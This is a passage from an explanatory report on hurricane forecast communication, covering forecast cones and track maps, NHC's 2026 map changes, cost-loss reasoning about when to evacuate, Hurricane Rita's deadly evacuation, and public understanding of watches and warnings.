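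This error probably does less harm than the others to someone inside the cone, since expecting too large a storm encourages preparation. But it could lead someone outside the cone to think the storm ends at the cone's edge.

### What goes wrong with sets of tracks

Showing a set of possible tracks avoids the cone's hard edge, and viewers can see that the lines are crowded in the middle and sparse at the sides. But each line draws attention to the places it crosses. Padilla and colleagues showed 43 students two oil rigs about 100 km apart and asked which would suffer more damage. One of the rigs always lay on a track, but the correct answer was always the rig closer to the centre of the forecast.

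The students chose the farther rig in 304 of 688 trials when it was on a track, and in 12 of 688 when the closer rig was on a track. A repeat with 35 students, who could also answer that the damage would be equal, gave a similar result. With the "equal" answers excluded, students chose the farther rig in 238 of 420 trials when it was on a track, and in 1 of 481 when it wasn't.

The tracks are only a sample, so a line across a town is very weak evidence that the storm will hit it. Another run of the same computer program could have put the line ten miles away. A map with 30 tracks could therefore give some people the same false confidence as the single line did in 2004, and alarm others needlessly.

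The students in the earlier wind speed experiment made a different mistake with the tracks. They expected a weaker storm where the lines were further apart, even though they had been told to assume the storm would hit the rig. This error was about twice as large with the tracks as with the cone.

Liu and colleagues tried to solve these problems by replacing the lines with symbols at individual positions. Their program takes all the storm's possible positions at one time, such as 36 hours ahead, and picks a smaller set that keeps the same overall pattern without the symbols overlapping. Each symbol can then show how strong or large the storm would be there. In their experiment, viewers confused uncertainty with storm size significantly less than with existing displays. But each map covers only one moment, so viewers need an animation or several maps to follow the storm.

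Millet and colleagues report that an earlier display of storm tracks by Cox and colleagues gave people more information about where the storm could go but was harder for them to interpret overall.

Another possibility is to add numbers to the map. *Developing Experimental Probabilistic Intensity Forecast Products for Landfalling Tropical Cyclones* (Eicher, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) surveyed Florida residents and analysed 1,058 responses. Some people saw the ordinary cone for a storm based on Elsa in 2021. The others saw one of four maps that added the chance of landfall in each region and the strongest winds that people there could reasonably expect. There were few significant differences in the results, but the ordinary cone scored higher for perceived ease of understanding, at 3.98 out of 5 against 3.60 to 3.81 for the new maps.

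After the researchers revised the maps, people understood some parts of the strength forecast better, and most preferred the extra probabilities. Nearly 90% wanted at least some percentages in their weather forecasts. Eicher and colleagues designed the maps to accompany the cone, not replace it, which seems wise because every alternative so far has created its own problems.

### Hurricane Ian

In September 2022, Hurricane Ian came ashore near Fort Myers as a strong Category 4, less than 36 hours after the official track had pointed to the Tampa Bay area. The storm had moved towards the right-hand edge of the cone. Henson reports that the surge reached well beyond that edge and caused major flooding as far south as Naples. Ian killed more than 150 people and caused about $113 billion in damage. *Hurricane Forecast Products Need a UX Makeover* (Millet, 2023) uses Ian to argue for redesigning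 forecast graphics.

The similarity to Charley is partly a matter of geography. Both hurricanes approached Florida's west coast at a shallow angle, so a small error to one side of the track meant a large error in where they came ashore. On a straight coast:

shift in landfall = sideways error ÷ sin(angle between track and coast)

A 40-mile sideways error in the forecast track moves the landfall by 40 miles if the storm is heading straight for the coast, but by 80 miles if it approaches at 30 degrees to the coast. The cone reflects this by covering a longer stretch of coast when the approach is slanted, but people who watch only the center line can easily miss it.

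The people flooded in Naples had a different problem. Someone there could have read the cone correctly, concluded that the centre would probably pass to the north, and still been in danger from the surge. That person needed the surge forecast. Evacuation decisions depend mainly on surge, and surge warnings can extend well beyond the cone.

A resident near Fort Myers might have left late because of the cone's center line, because the forecast had changed, or because an evacuation order came late. The storm's track and the flooding don't show how many people left late for each reason, so blaming the cone for every death outside it or near its edge would be a mistake.

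ERG's review also suggests that the cone isn't always decisive. In one study of mid-Atlantic residents, 61% said they never or only occasionally used hurricane graphics when deciding whether to evacuate. But after Charley, most people in every area surveyed said the cone had been very important to their decision.

### Inland alerts on the 2026 map

Until 2026, the standard cone map showed watches and warnings only along the coast, so an inland town under a hurricane warning could appear to have no alert. In early 2024, NHC announced a version that also showed inland alerts, partly to make the inland wind risk clearer, as Axios' *The National Hurricane Center's new, experimental forecast cone* (2024) reported. NHC tested the map for two seasons.

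The new map became standard around 15 May 2026, under the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-27* (2026). It has pink and blue stripes where a hurricane watch and a tropical storm warning overlap. It also shades all five days of the cone the same way, whereas the old map stippled the last two.

For Hurricane Milton in 2024, the old map had a line of colour around Florida's coast. The new version of the same forecast shows the hurricane warning stretching almost all the way across the peninsula, including Orlando, which would help people see that the danger didn't end at the beach or at the edge of the cone. According to the National Hurricane Center, users strongly supported the change, and social science research suggested that it helped communicate the wind risk without making the map too complicated.

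Inland alerts could help in a storm like Michael, which caused billions of dollars in wind damage across Georgia in 2018. But the map still doesn't show rain, so the alerts wouldn't have shown the danger of Helene's floods in the southern Appalachians.

### The experimental cone and its 90%

In 2026, NHC also began testing a cone that uses ellipses instead of circles, alongside the standard one. A storm can be ahead of or behind its forecast position (along-track error) or to the left or right of it (cross-track error). Along-track errors tend to be larger, especially four and five days ahead. A circle allows equally for both, so it is too wide across the track for its length along the track.

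The axes of each ellipse come from the 90th percentiles of the two kinds of error over the previous five years. National Hurricane Center (2026) states that the storm's centre should therefore stay inside each ellipse 90% of the time, but this doesn't follow from the method NHC describes.

Suppose 90% of storms are within the along-track limit and 90% are within the cross-track limit. If the two errors are independent, only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of storms are within both. Those limits form a rectangle, and the ellipse inside it leaves out the corners. If both errors also follow a bell curve, each 90% limit is 1.645 standard deviations from the forecast, and the share of storms inside the ellipse is:

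1 − e^(−1.645² ÷ 2) = 74%

To hold 90% of storms, the ellipse would have to be about 30% longer and 30% wider.

Real errors aren't exactly independent or bell-shaped, so the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower than 74%. It can't be more than 90%, because every storm inside the ellipse is also within the along-track limit, and only 90% of storms are within that limit.

The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-22* (2026) says only that NHC calculates the ellipse using the 90th percentiles, and reports no test of the finished ellipses against past storms. NHC may have lengthened the axes until the ellipses held 90% of past storm positions, without describing this step, or it may have assumed that combining two 90% limits produces an ellipse that holds 90% of positions.

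The width of the new cone doesn't settle the question. Berg told Henson that the cone gets much longer but not much wider. The table shows how wide it would be under each method relative to the present cone, assuming independent, bell-shaped errors. Figures are rounded to the nearest 5%.

| Size of along-track errors | Axes at the 90th percentiles | Axes long enough to hold 90% of storms |
|---|---|---|
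| Same as cross-track errors | 10% wider | 45% wider |
| 1.5 times cross-track errors | 10% narrower | 15% wider |

A slightly wider cone could come from taking the 90th percentile of each kind of error separately, if along-track and cross-track errors are about equal, or from ellipses that actually contain 90% of storm positions, if along-track errors are larger. NHC could show which is right by publishing the share of past storm positions that fell inside the ellipses. It should also publish how often the whole track stayed inside the cone, as it used to for the standard cone, because a storm that is early or late can be outside an ellipse but still inside the cone.

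### What a larger cone gains and loses

If the new ellipses hold 90% of storms, a storm's centre will be outside the ellipse for a given forecast time only one time in ten, instead of one in three. That is closer to what people assume the cone means. It would also match NHC's surge forecasts, which give a height that the water has only a 10% chance of exceeding. Berg describes the aim as showing a reasonable worst case.

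The drawback is that more people will be inside a cone when nothing happens to them. If NHC had kept the circles and enlarged them to hold 90% of storms, the 48-hour radius would have grown from 62 to about 90 nautical miles, assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve and are spread equally in all directions. For a storm heading straight for the coast, the larger circle would have put about 56 more nautical miles of shoreline inside the cone.

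Ellipses add less, because most of the extra area is ahead of or behind the storm. But when a storm moves parallel to the coast, the extra length also covers more coast.

Being in the cone burdens people much less than being under a warning. Gina Eosco, who directs the weather research office at NHC's parent agency, told Henson that the public sees the cone as an area of concern and a reason to keep checking the forecast. Checking the forecast unnecessarily does little harm, so a fairly wide cone makes sense, provided people don't start evacuating whenever they are inside it.

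A larger cone wouldn't correct most of the misreadings, though. It would still have an edge, and people just outside might feel even safer if they knew it held 90% of storms. It would also still look like a growing storm. And it would have helped little in Punta Gorda in 2004 or Fort Myers in 2022, because both were already inside the cone.

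## Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

A governor or county official who can order an evacuation has to decide whether the forecast justifies one. An early order is more likely to be unnecessary, but a late one may leave some people behind. Officials can compare the two by estimating how much harm each kind of mistake would do and how often they would make it.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting costs C whether or not the hurricane comes, that a strike on an unprotected place causes a loss of L, and that acting in time prevents all of it. If the chance of a strike is p, acting costs C and doing nothing costs pL on average. The official should act if C is less than pL, which means:

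p > C ÷ L

Regnier and Harr start from this rule in *Assessment of the Value of Tropical Cyclone Track Forecasts*. Both worked at the US Naval Postgraduate School, and Regnier later produced much of the research on timing hurricane decisions.

Acting rarely prevents everything. If it prevents only a share e of the loss, the official pays C and still expects to lose p(1 − e)L, so the rule becomes:

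p > C ÷ eL

Acting is worthwhile when the probability exceeds the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting prevents. The table uses a cost of 10 and an unprotected loss of 150.

| Share of the loss that acting prevents | Act if the chance of a strike is above |
|---|---|
| 100% | 6.7% |
| 60% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 66.7% |

A small chance of disaster is enough to justify action that is effective and imposes little burden, but even a likely strike may not justify action that comes too late to do much good.

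Only preventable losses should count in the decision to act now or wait. MacKenzie and Regnier (2015) point out in *A Hurricane Decision Simulator for the U.S. Marine Corps Reserve Forces* that flood damage to a building shouldn't affect the decision to evacuate it, because the building will flood either way.

### Adding time

The basic rule treats the decision as a one-time choice, but NHC updates its forecast every six hours, and an official who doesn't act now can still act later. In a hypothetical example, a storm has a 10% chance of striking a town in 72 hours. By 36 hours before the possible strike, there is a 25% chance that the probability will have risen to 40% and a 75% chance that it will have fallen to zero.

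The possible later forecasts average 10%, as they should. An official who expected the probability to rise on average should already be using a higher number. *Roads or Radar* (Kim and Bickel, 2008) builds the same condition into its model of evacuation decisions.

Acting at 72 hours costs 10 and prevents the whole loss of 150. Acting is justified under the basic rule because the 10% probability is above the 6.7% threshold.

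Now suppose the official waits, and that acting at 36 hours would still prevent 60% of the loss. Three times in four, the threat disappears and the official spends nothing. Otherwise the town pays 10 to act and has a 40% chance of losing the remaining 60:

¼ × (10 + 40% × 60) = 8.5

Waiting is cheaper than acting early, even though acting early was better than never acting.

But if late action would prevent only 10% of the loss, a strike would still cost 135. Acting at 36 hours would then cost 10 + 40% × 135 = 64 on average, compared with 60 for doing nothing. The official would be better off not acting at all, and the expected cost of having waited would be:

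¼ × 40% × 150 = 15

With these numbers, waiting is better than acting early only if late action prevents more than half of the loss.

A town could also spend a little at 72 hours to make late action more effective, for example by putting bus drivers on standby and moving barriers to the motorway ramps. If this preparation costs 1 and lets late action prevent 60% of the loss instead of 10%, preparing and then waiting costs 1 + 8.5 = 9.5, which is less than either acting early or waiting unprepared.

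The table shows what would happen over 100 such storms, ten of which strike.

| Plan | Evacuations | False alarms | Spent on preparing and evacuating | Loss from strikes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate at 72 hours | 100 | 90 | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Wait unprepared (late action prevents 10%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Prepare, then wait (late action prevents 60%) | 25 | 15 | 350 | 600 | 950 |

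Preparing first is only slightly cheaper than evacuating early, but it cuts false alarms from 90 to 15. In return, the town accepts some loss in each of the ten strikes.

### Why there are two alerts

Issuing a watch before a warning lets a community prepare first and decide later. The watch prompts easy steps that make later action faster, such as filling the car and finding the shutters, and the warning prompts the more disruptive ones. With only one alert, forecasters would have to choose between issuing it early, when most places under it would not be hit, and issuing it late to people who hadn't started preparing.

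A watch is therefore useful only if people act on it. In the example, preparing is worthwhile if it costs no more than 1.5. If everyone ignored the watch, the town would have to choose between evacuating at 72 hours and being caught unprepared.

The US Marine Forces Reserve, which had 1,600 staff in New Orleans, has a plan with more than two stages. MacKenzie and Regnier describe six decisions for its commander.

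| Hours before landfall | Decision |
|---|---|
| 96 | Send an advance team to the alternate headquarters |
| 96 | Send liaison officers to local emergency centres |
| 72 | Send the rest of the relocation staff |
| 72 | Activate a small group to stay behind and assess damage |
| 60 | Order everyone else to evacuate or shelter in place |
| 48 | Transfer command to the alternate headquarters |

The first steps cost relatively little, but an evacuation costs $250,000 to $300,000 a day and typically lasts 7 to 14 days if a hurricane strikes, or roughly $2 million to $4 million in total, plus the disruption to normal work. *The Hurricane Decision Simulator* (Regnier and MacKenzie, 2017) shows a later version of the plan that counts the hours until 39-mph winds arrive, as watches and warnings do, instead of the hours until landfall.

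Waiting is risky for the Marines partly because other people are leaving too. Louisiana evacuates in phases at 50, 40 and 30 hours before landfall. If the commander waits until 30 to 40 hours before landfall, the staff will be stuck in evacuation traffic and may reach Fort Worth, Texas, a day or more late. The share of the loss that late action prevents therefore depends on how many others also waited.

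US military bases use four levels of readiness, for destructive winds expected within 72, 48, 24 and 12 hours. *Objective guidance for use in setting tropical cyclone conditions of readiness* (Sampson, Schumacher and colleagues, 2012) notes that the first level may involve only getting emergency supplies, while the later ones are far more costly. Sampson and colleagues developed a computer aid that recommends a level when the probability of strong winds passes a threshold, and tested it on 113 cases.

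### How much waiting saves

Regnier and Harr (2006) calculated the value of waiting for a better forecast in Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*. Lederer (2008) explains their method in detail in *The Effect of Tropical Cyclone Characteristics on U.S. Landfall Probability*.

They began with the tracks of 538 Atlantic storms from 1950 to 2002. They divided the ocean into one-degree squares of latitude and longitude, and counted how often storms in each square moved to each neighbouring square in the next six hours. In part of the Caribbean and nearby Atlantic, where a turn greatly affects where a storm lands, they also tracked the storm's direction. From these counts they could work out the chance that a storm in any square would eventually strike the target, and how that chance was likely to change as the storm moved.

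The decision-maker in their model has one protective action, which costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The cost stays the same until there is only just enough time to finish, then rises until it equals the whole loss when the storm arrives. Regnier and Harr compared two rules:

- Under the static rule, prepare as soon as the cost is no more than the chance of a strike times the loss.
- Under the dynamic rule, prepare only if that costs no more than waiting six hours and then making the best choice.

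The dynamic rule subtracts the value of waiting from the expected loss:

prepare if C < pL − value of waiting

In the invented example, with late action preventing 60% of the loss, never acting would cost 15 and waiting costs 8.5, so the value of waiting is 6.5. Acting now costs 10 and so saves only 5 compared with never acting. The official should therefore wait.

The dynamic rule reduced expected costs by 0–6% in Norfolk and 0–8% in Galveston. It saved most when preparation took between 24 and 60 hours, which includes most of the clearance times discussed earlier. In that range, waiting 6 to 12 hours often brought a usefully better forecast. In a simulation of 10,000 storms, the rule cut false alarms by about 25%, but slightly more storms struck places that had prepared late or not at all.

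These savings are modest, and they depend on a simple model. It predicted storms only from the movements of past ones, which is much less accurate than using NHC's forecasts, and it didn't distinguish weak storms from strong ones. It also allowed only one kind of preparation, so it couldn't measure the benefit of starting with cheaper preparations. *Information forecasting for hurricane preparation* (Regnier and Harr, 2006) argues that an official using the rule would also need to know how much the next forecast was likely to improve.

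A later study gives some support to acting early. Lowe, Evans and Young (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Hurricane Evacuation Casualties and Costs in Florida*, simulated more than 400,000 evacuations of the Florida coast. Longer lead times let more households get out, which reduced the cost of casualties. They raised the combined cost of casualties and evacuation by a few percent at most.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because in both, timing makes only a small difference to the average total of expense and harm. The money saved by waiting roughly balances the extra harm. Timing has a larger effect on who bears the losses. If officials wait, fewer households evacuate unnecessarily, but more people are still there when a hurricane arrives. An official mainly concerned with deaths could reasonably order an early evacuation and accept a slightly higher total.

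### The false alarms officials have to accept

Some officials might prefer to set a limit on failures instead of putting a price on them. Regnier's *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty* (2008) calculates that if officials want no more than a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane that strikes, at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms. In some places, the figure is over 90%.

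Suppose ten hurricanes strike a town, and officials evacuate it before nine of them. If 76% of their evacuation orders were false alarms, they would order about 38 evacuations, 29 of them unnecessary. At a false alarm rate of 90%, they would order 90 evacuations, 81 of them unnecessary.

A hurricane of Category 3 or above makes landfall in New Orleans about once every 19 years, according to MacKenzie and Regnier. If officials evacuated the city for nine out of ten of those storms, they would order an evacuation about every five years if 76% of evacuations were false alarms, and about every two years if 90% were.

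Regnier used a model of storm motion based on past tracks and typical clearance times. Kim and Bickel report that she studied four locations, and that storms that went on to strike often looked much like those that didn't. More than about 30 hours ahead, the two were usually hard to tell apart. Many evacuations have to start earlier than that, so officials can't avoid most of the false alarms by reading the forecast more carefully.

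Better forecasts should have lowered these percentages since 2008. The radius of the 72-hour circle in NHC's forecast cone fell from 179 nautical miles in 2007 to 95 in 2026. But the problem remains. *Evacuation Plans for Naval Station Newport and Aquidneck Island Under Uncertainty*, a thesis on evacuating part of Rhode Island, describes a model whose plans evacuated most vulnerable communities before storms that struck, but also included large evacuations for threatening storms that missed.

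### What six hours are worth

The other way to reduce false alarms is to need less lead time. Regnier (2008) estimated that cutting the lead time for decisions from 72 to 48 hours around major population centres could save hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs, though the amount would vary widely by location. The saving depends heavily on how many miles of coast officials would evacuate, which Kim and Bickel give as 460.

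*What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) used NHC forecasts from the 2014 to 2018 seasons to measure how false alarms, misses and expected annual costs changed with the lead time a decision-maker needed. For decisions 48 to 72 hours ahead, each six-hour reduction in lead time could lower the false alarm rate by more than 10% in some regions. If that is a relative reduction, a rate of 80% would fall below 72%.

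Kim and Bickel (2007) point out that investment in faster evacuation lets officials wait longer and act on better information, which is a good reason to spend the money before any storm exists. A reversible motorway lane might therefore prevent an unnecessary evacuation as well as speed up a necessary one. Persuading residents to leave promptly might do the same. In a simulation of Hillsborough County, it shortened the evacuation when extra road capacity didn't.

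### Hurricane Rita and the cost of leaving

In September 2005, Hurricane Rita crossed the Gulf of Mexico towards Texas, less than a month after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans. Rita strengthened from Category 2 to Category 5 in 24 hours. Forecasts since Monday had pointed to the upper Texas coast, which includes Galveston and Houston.

People began leaving in huge numbers on Wednesday, while the storm was still 620 miles from Galveston. Officials ordered coastal areas to evacuate from 6 pm that day, but the roads were already jammed, according to the official storm record (National Weather Service, 2005). Officials estimated that more than 2.5 million people left. Many lived inland, where the storm surge couldn't reach them.

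Early on Thursday, the storm turned slightly to the right. It made landfall near the Louisiana border at about 2:30 am on Saturday as a Category 3 hurricane and did not hit Houston or Galveston directly.

Meanwhile, people were stuck for hours in extreme heat. Drives out of the area took 18 to 24 hours on average, according to The Texas Tribune's *Will Another Traffic Nightmare Precede the Next Big Storm?* (2015). Cars ran out of fuel and blocked the lanes. A bus carrying nursing home residents caught fire, killing 23 people. Eric Pallares spent 25 hours driving from Houston to Dallas with his newborn son, a trip that normally took under four. When he got home, he found some fallen trees and said it "just looked like we had a rain storm."

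The death counts differ because sources cover different areas and define evacuation deaths differently.

| Source | Deaths |
|---|---|
| National Weather Service | At least 49 indirect deaths in its part of southeast Texas, mostly from heat and moving the elderly; 3 directly from the storm |
| The Texas Tribune | 139 linked to Rita by the state; 73 of them before it reached Texas |
| Public Health Watch (2026) | 107 in the evacuation; 6 Texans killed by the storm |

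US Deadly Events' *2005 — Sep 22-24, Hurricane Rita, FL Keys, Louisiana and especially Texas* gives other counts of Texas deaths, ranging from 90 to 118. By any of these counts, the evacuation killed many more Texans than the wind and water did.

That doesn't prove officials should have waited. If they had waited until Thursday morning, they would have seen the forecast move away from Houston. But if the storm hadn't turned, people in Galveston would have had about a day and a half to get through the traffic before conditions worsened on Friday afternoon. Waiting also wouldn't have kept everyone at home, since so many people left without an order.

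Better preparation might have helped more. Texas opened the inbound lanes of two interstates to outbound traffic more than a day after the mass evacuation began, because workers first had to barricade over 100 ramps. The state later improved its plans. When Hurricane Ike threatened the same area in 2008, more than 1.5 million people left, trips averaged six to eight hours, and by one count seven people died before landfall. The smaller number of evacuees probably explains part of the improvement.

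Rita also shows that evacuating can kill people, and that whether people should leave depends on where they live. The evacuation killed 107 of 2.5 million evacuees, or about 4 in every 100,000. Suppose a hurricane would kill 100 in every 100,000 people who stayed in a surge zone, and 1 in every 100,000 who stayed inland. Counting only deaths, people in the surge zone should leave if the chance of a strike is above 4%, but people inland should stay even if the strike is certain. If people inland leave anyway, they also slow down those leaving the surge zone.

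The journey is especially dangerous for frail people. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* cites research on Katrina, Rita and two later hurricanes that found nursing home residents who evacuated were more likely to die than those who sheltered in place. This may be partly because homes in greater danger were more likely to evacuate. Staying can also be deadly. Twelve residents of a home near Miami died after Hurricane Irma cut the power to its air conditioning in 2017.

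### Deaths and money on one scale

The cost-loss rule needs C and L in the same unit, so someone has to assign a monetary value to deaths. *The Cost of Hurricane Evacuations* (Gellman, Hennighausen and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard economic version of the rule, which is that a risk-neutral official should order an evacuation when the expected value of the lives saved exceeds the cost of evacuating.

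They estimated that cost from mobile phone records showing how far people were willing to travel to escape hurricanes between 2018 and 2023. It ranged from $11 million to more than $120 million per storm, excluding expenses such as hotel rooms. On average, this was about a tenth of the value of the lives lost in the storm, but it occasionally exceeded their full value.

Gellman and colleagues warn against concluding that officials evacuated too many people in those cases. A low death toll may mean that the evacuation worked, and nobody knows how many would have died without it.

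Other estimates of the cost are much higher. Lederer cites a common figure of $1 million per mile of coast, which would come to $460 million for the stretch in Regnier's study. A University of Virginia researcher said in WVTF's *UVA hopes to improve hurricane evacuation orders* (2024) that an evacuation costs a household $2,000 to $5,000 on average, so 100,000 households would spend $200 million to $500 million. The threshold for evacuating is proportional to the cost, so a fourfold difference in cost estimates changes the threshold by a factor of four.

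The value of a life matters just as much. In the invented example, waiting costs less than acting early when late action prevents 60% of the loss. But if a higher value of life raised the loss from an unprotected strike from 150 to 200, waiting would cost 10.5, preparing and then waiting would cost 11.5, and acting early would still cost 10. The official should then order the evacuation at 72 hours.

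Taylor (2007), in *Eastern North Carolina Marine Corps Forces and Installations High Intensity Hurricane Evacuation*, examined this choice for real bases. A full evacuation would have cost $30 million to $50 million. The bases were 12 to 17 miles inland and faced little risk from storm surge, and their shelters could withstand winds of 105 knots (about 120 mph). Taylor found that staying through the storm was about as risky as traveling to escape it, and concluded that a full evacuation wasn't the best option. But the results were sensitive to the value he placed on deaths.

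Taylor also calculated expected deaths separately from expected costs, which seems sensible. The commander can then see how many extra deaths a cheaper plan might bring, and has to decide openly whether the saving is worth it. Over the 100 storms in the invented example, preparing and waiting saves 650 in preparation and evacuation costs but adds 600 in losses. If each unit is $1 million and the added losses consist of 100 deaths, the plan saves $6.5 million per extra death, so an official who values a life at $10 million would reject it.

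More detailed cost models don't remove the need for this judgement. Calvo's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* describes a model by Sneh Gulati and Buck Sampson that adds injuries, evacuation and lost public trust to the usual damage costs. The model puts the average cost of an injury at $133,066, which looks more exact than any estimate of the cost of lost trust could be.

### Blame

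Officials have their own reasons to act early or late. A mayor who doesn't order an evacuation may lose office if people drown. If the mayor orders one and the storm doesn't hit, hotels and shops lose a weekend's income and complain. *Trade-offs in a Tempest*, a study of local officials, describes how they set their threshold for evacuating by the harm they expect from each kind of mistake. They also consider groups whose support they need, so the threshold may not be the best one for the public as a whole.

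The cost-loss rule shows how large this effect could be. With a cost of 10 and a loss of 150, the threshold for acting is 6.7%. An official who fears blame for deaths and counts the loss as 300 would act at 3.3%. An official under pressure from businesses who counts the cost as 20 would wait for 13.3%, though both might believe they were only following the forecast.

In *Evacuation decision-making*, Fournier describes how emergency managers in Lee County, Florida, where Hurricane Ian came ashore in 2022, tried to include how much risk officials would accept in their decision model. Writing down a threshold for acting before the season would make it harder to change under pressure and would help officials justify their decision after a false alarm. Training might also help. According to *Higher numeracy skills led to better hurricane evacuation decisions by government officials* (2021), Noah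 Dormady and colleagues found that officials made better evacuation choices when they had better number skills or fuller forecast information.

Few officials face more than a handful of serious storms, so they can't learn much from experience. MacKenzie and Regnier built their simulator to make up for this. A commander can work through a storm in about ten minutes, deciding again at each new forecast, then repeat the exercise with dozens of other storms. The simulator doesn't grade the decisions, because a good decision can turn out badly.

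### Moving some people first

Officials can evacuate people in stages, starting with those who need the most time, as the Florida Keys do with visitors. Live Science's *Hurricane Evacuations* describes a similar proposal to move tourists and the elderly out first.

The gain can be large. Suppose the same town's total evacuation cost of 10 and unprotected loss of 150 are each split equally between two groups. Acting late would prevent only 10% of the loss for the slow group, who need buses and ambulances, but 90% for the fast group, who have cars.

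| Plan | Slow group | Fast group | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone leaves at 72 hours | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Everyone waits | 7.5 | 2 | 9.5 |
| Slow group leaves at 72 hours, fast group waits | 5 | 2 | 7 |

Phasing costs less than either uniform plan because each group leaves at the time that suits it. It should also spread out the traffic, which would make the fast group's late departure safer.

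It is hard to get the second group to stay until its turn. During Hurricane Rita, people who had no order to leave filled the roads ahead of people who did. Voluntary orders may not help, since Gellman and colleagues found that people responded strongly to mandatory evacuation orders but no more to voluntary ones than to no order at all. The slow group also often includes the people most likely to be harmed by the journey, and sending them first means moving them when the forecast is least certain. A nursing home on high ground with a working generator may do better to stock more fuel than to evacuate.

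## Whether people understand the alerts and keep heeding them after false alarms

A hurricane warning protects only people who know what it means and still believe it. In surveys, many Americans can't match "watch" and "warning" to their definitions, though most seem to take alerts more seriously as they escalate. The evidence on false alarms is mixed. They seem to have had little effect on who evacuated the South Carolina coast in 1996. But in a laboratory experiment they made people less willing to follow advice, and tornadoes kill more people in areas with more false alarms.

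### Which is worse, a watch or a warning?

Jacks, Horvitz and colleagues, in *Improving NWS Communication*, point out that "watch" and "warning" both begin with "wa", and give examples of people who took a watch to be more urgent than a warning. Some associated "warning" with what a police officer gives a driver instead of a ticket, and "watch" with someone shouting "Watch out!"

Little data exists on how well people understand the hurricane terms themselves. PEER, an advocacy group for public employees, quotes a post-storm assessment from the 2004 hurricane season in which nearly half of respondents couldn't define hurricane watches and warnings.

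The best figures for other weather are in the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification* (2018), from a project of the same name to make the agency's alerts easier to understand. In February and March 2018, ERG tested 7,492 adults on the alert terms for six kinds of weather.

| Type of weather | Respondents | Correct on the watch | Correct on the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter storms, mild regions | 1,410 | 70.6% | 43.1% |
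| Winter storms, cold regions | 1,298 | 68.9% | 43.8% |
| Severe thunderstorms | 1,501 | 43.5% | 56.8% |
| Tornadoes | 700 | 67.3% | 70.6% |
| Coastal floods | 690 | 41.6% | 55.6% |
| Flash floods | 841 | 50.0% | 64.5% |
| Other floods | 1,052 | 44.4% | 43.6% |

The winter results may look different because ERG asked the question differently. In those two surveys, people saw a term and chose among three definitions, while in the other five they saw a definition and chose a term.

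The advisory, an alert for less serious weather than a warning, confused people most. Only 14.5% and 17.4% of respondents got the winter advisory right, about half the share expected from guessing, so most must have had a specific wrong idea of what it meant.

Tornado alerts are the closest match to hurricane alerts because both have a watch and a warning with no advisory in between. About 70% of people understood the tornado alerts. But everyone in the coastal flood survey lived within ten miles of the coast, and only 42% of them recognised the definition of a coastal flood watch. Understanding of hurricane alerts could be anywhere between 42% and 70%.

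People who can't define the alerts can also still know which one is worse. In companion surveys for *Hazard Simplification Project*, Williams (2018) asked people what they would do as a heatwave or windstorm developed. With the existing heat alerts, people felt more at risk and planned more action at each step from watch to advisory to warning, though the weather information that accompanied each alert may explain some of the increase. The wind alerts worked less well. People felt less at risk under a wind advisory than under a high wind watch, even though an advisory means that the wind has arrived or is about to.

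### Why the two words survived

ERG also tested replacements for the existing terms. People read about an approaching storm with either the old or the new wording and said how they would respond. The table shows in how many of 64 comparisons each replacement for "watch" made a statistically significant difference.

| Replacement for "watch" | Stronger response than to "watch" | Weaker response than to "watch" |
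|---|---|---|
| Outlook | 0% | 46.9% |
| Notice | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| Possible event | 1.6% | 20.3% |
| Possible conditions | 0% | 23.4% |

None of the alternatives was better overall. In Williams's survey, too, "High Wind Watch" did better than every alternative. People respond to the word "watch" even if they can't define it.

The case for keeping the term "warning" was weaker. People responded more strongly to a colour-coded "Level Red" warning than to an ordinary warning in 39% of comparisons, and never less strongly. ERG recommended combining the best parts of the new systems and introducing any change slowly.

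The National Weather Service decided to keep "watch" and "warning" and drop "advisory". Its *Public Information Statement 21-12* (2021) attributes much of the confusion to people mixing up "advisory" with "watch". The agency also had reason to be cautious about changing the system, since nearly three-quarters of the emergency managers who responded to earlier research had praised it. For the agency's *The NWS Hazard Simplification Project* (2017), ERG collected nearly 4,500 responses on how far organisations had built the terms into their laws and procedures, and found that organisations relied on "advisory" the least.

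Under the plan, a watch would tell people to prepare and a warning would tell them to act. Less serious weather would get a plain headline, such as "SNOW" followed by a description of road conditions. According to the National Weather Service's *NWS Hazard Simplification Project*, 77% of forecasters who responded agreed with the change, but only 55% of about 80,000 members of the public did. Some of the public thought the service meant to stop issuing alerts altogether.

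The change is late: the National Weather Service first said that it would happen no earlier than 2024, and the service's *Hazard Simplification Project* later moved that to 2025. In October 2024, the service even created a new advisory by renaming the Wind Chill Advisory the Cold Weather Advisory, as ForecastWatch's *NWS Changes Winter Weather Headlines* (2024) reported. The service's *Public Information Statement 26-62* (1 September 2026) still treats advisories as a current product.

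Hurricane watches and warnings will stay the same whenever the change comes. NHC's regular storm bulletins are also called advisories and will keep that name, so coastal residents will still see the most confusing word in the system every six hours.

### South Carolina after Bertha and Fran

In 1996, Hurricanes Bertha and Fran both seemed to be heading for South Carolina. The governor ordered almost the same coastal evacuation each time, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter used the two storms to test whether the unnecessary evacuation for Bertha made people ignore the order for Fran.

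*Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reports interviews with 128 residents of Hilton Head and 143 of Myrtle Beach, held at the entrances to large shops less than two weeks after Hurricane Fran. Of these residents, 42% had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm, and 76% had made the same choice both times.

If those percentages all describe the same people, they also show how many changed their minds in each direction:

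| Choice | Share of residents |
|---|---|
| Left for both storms | 39% |
| Stayed for both storms | 37% |
| Stayed for Bertha, left for Fran | 21% |
| Left for Bertha, stayed for Fran | 3% |

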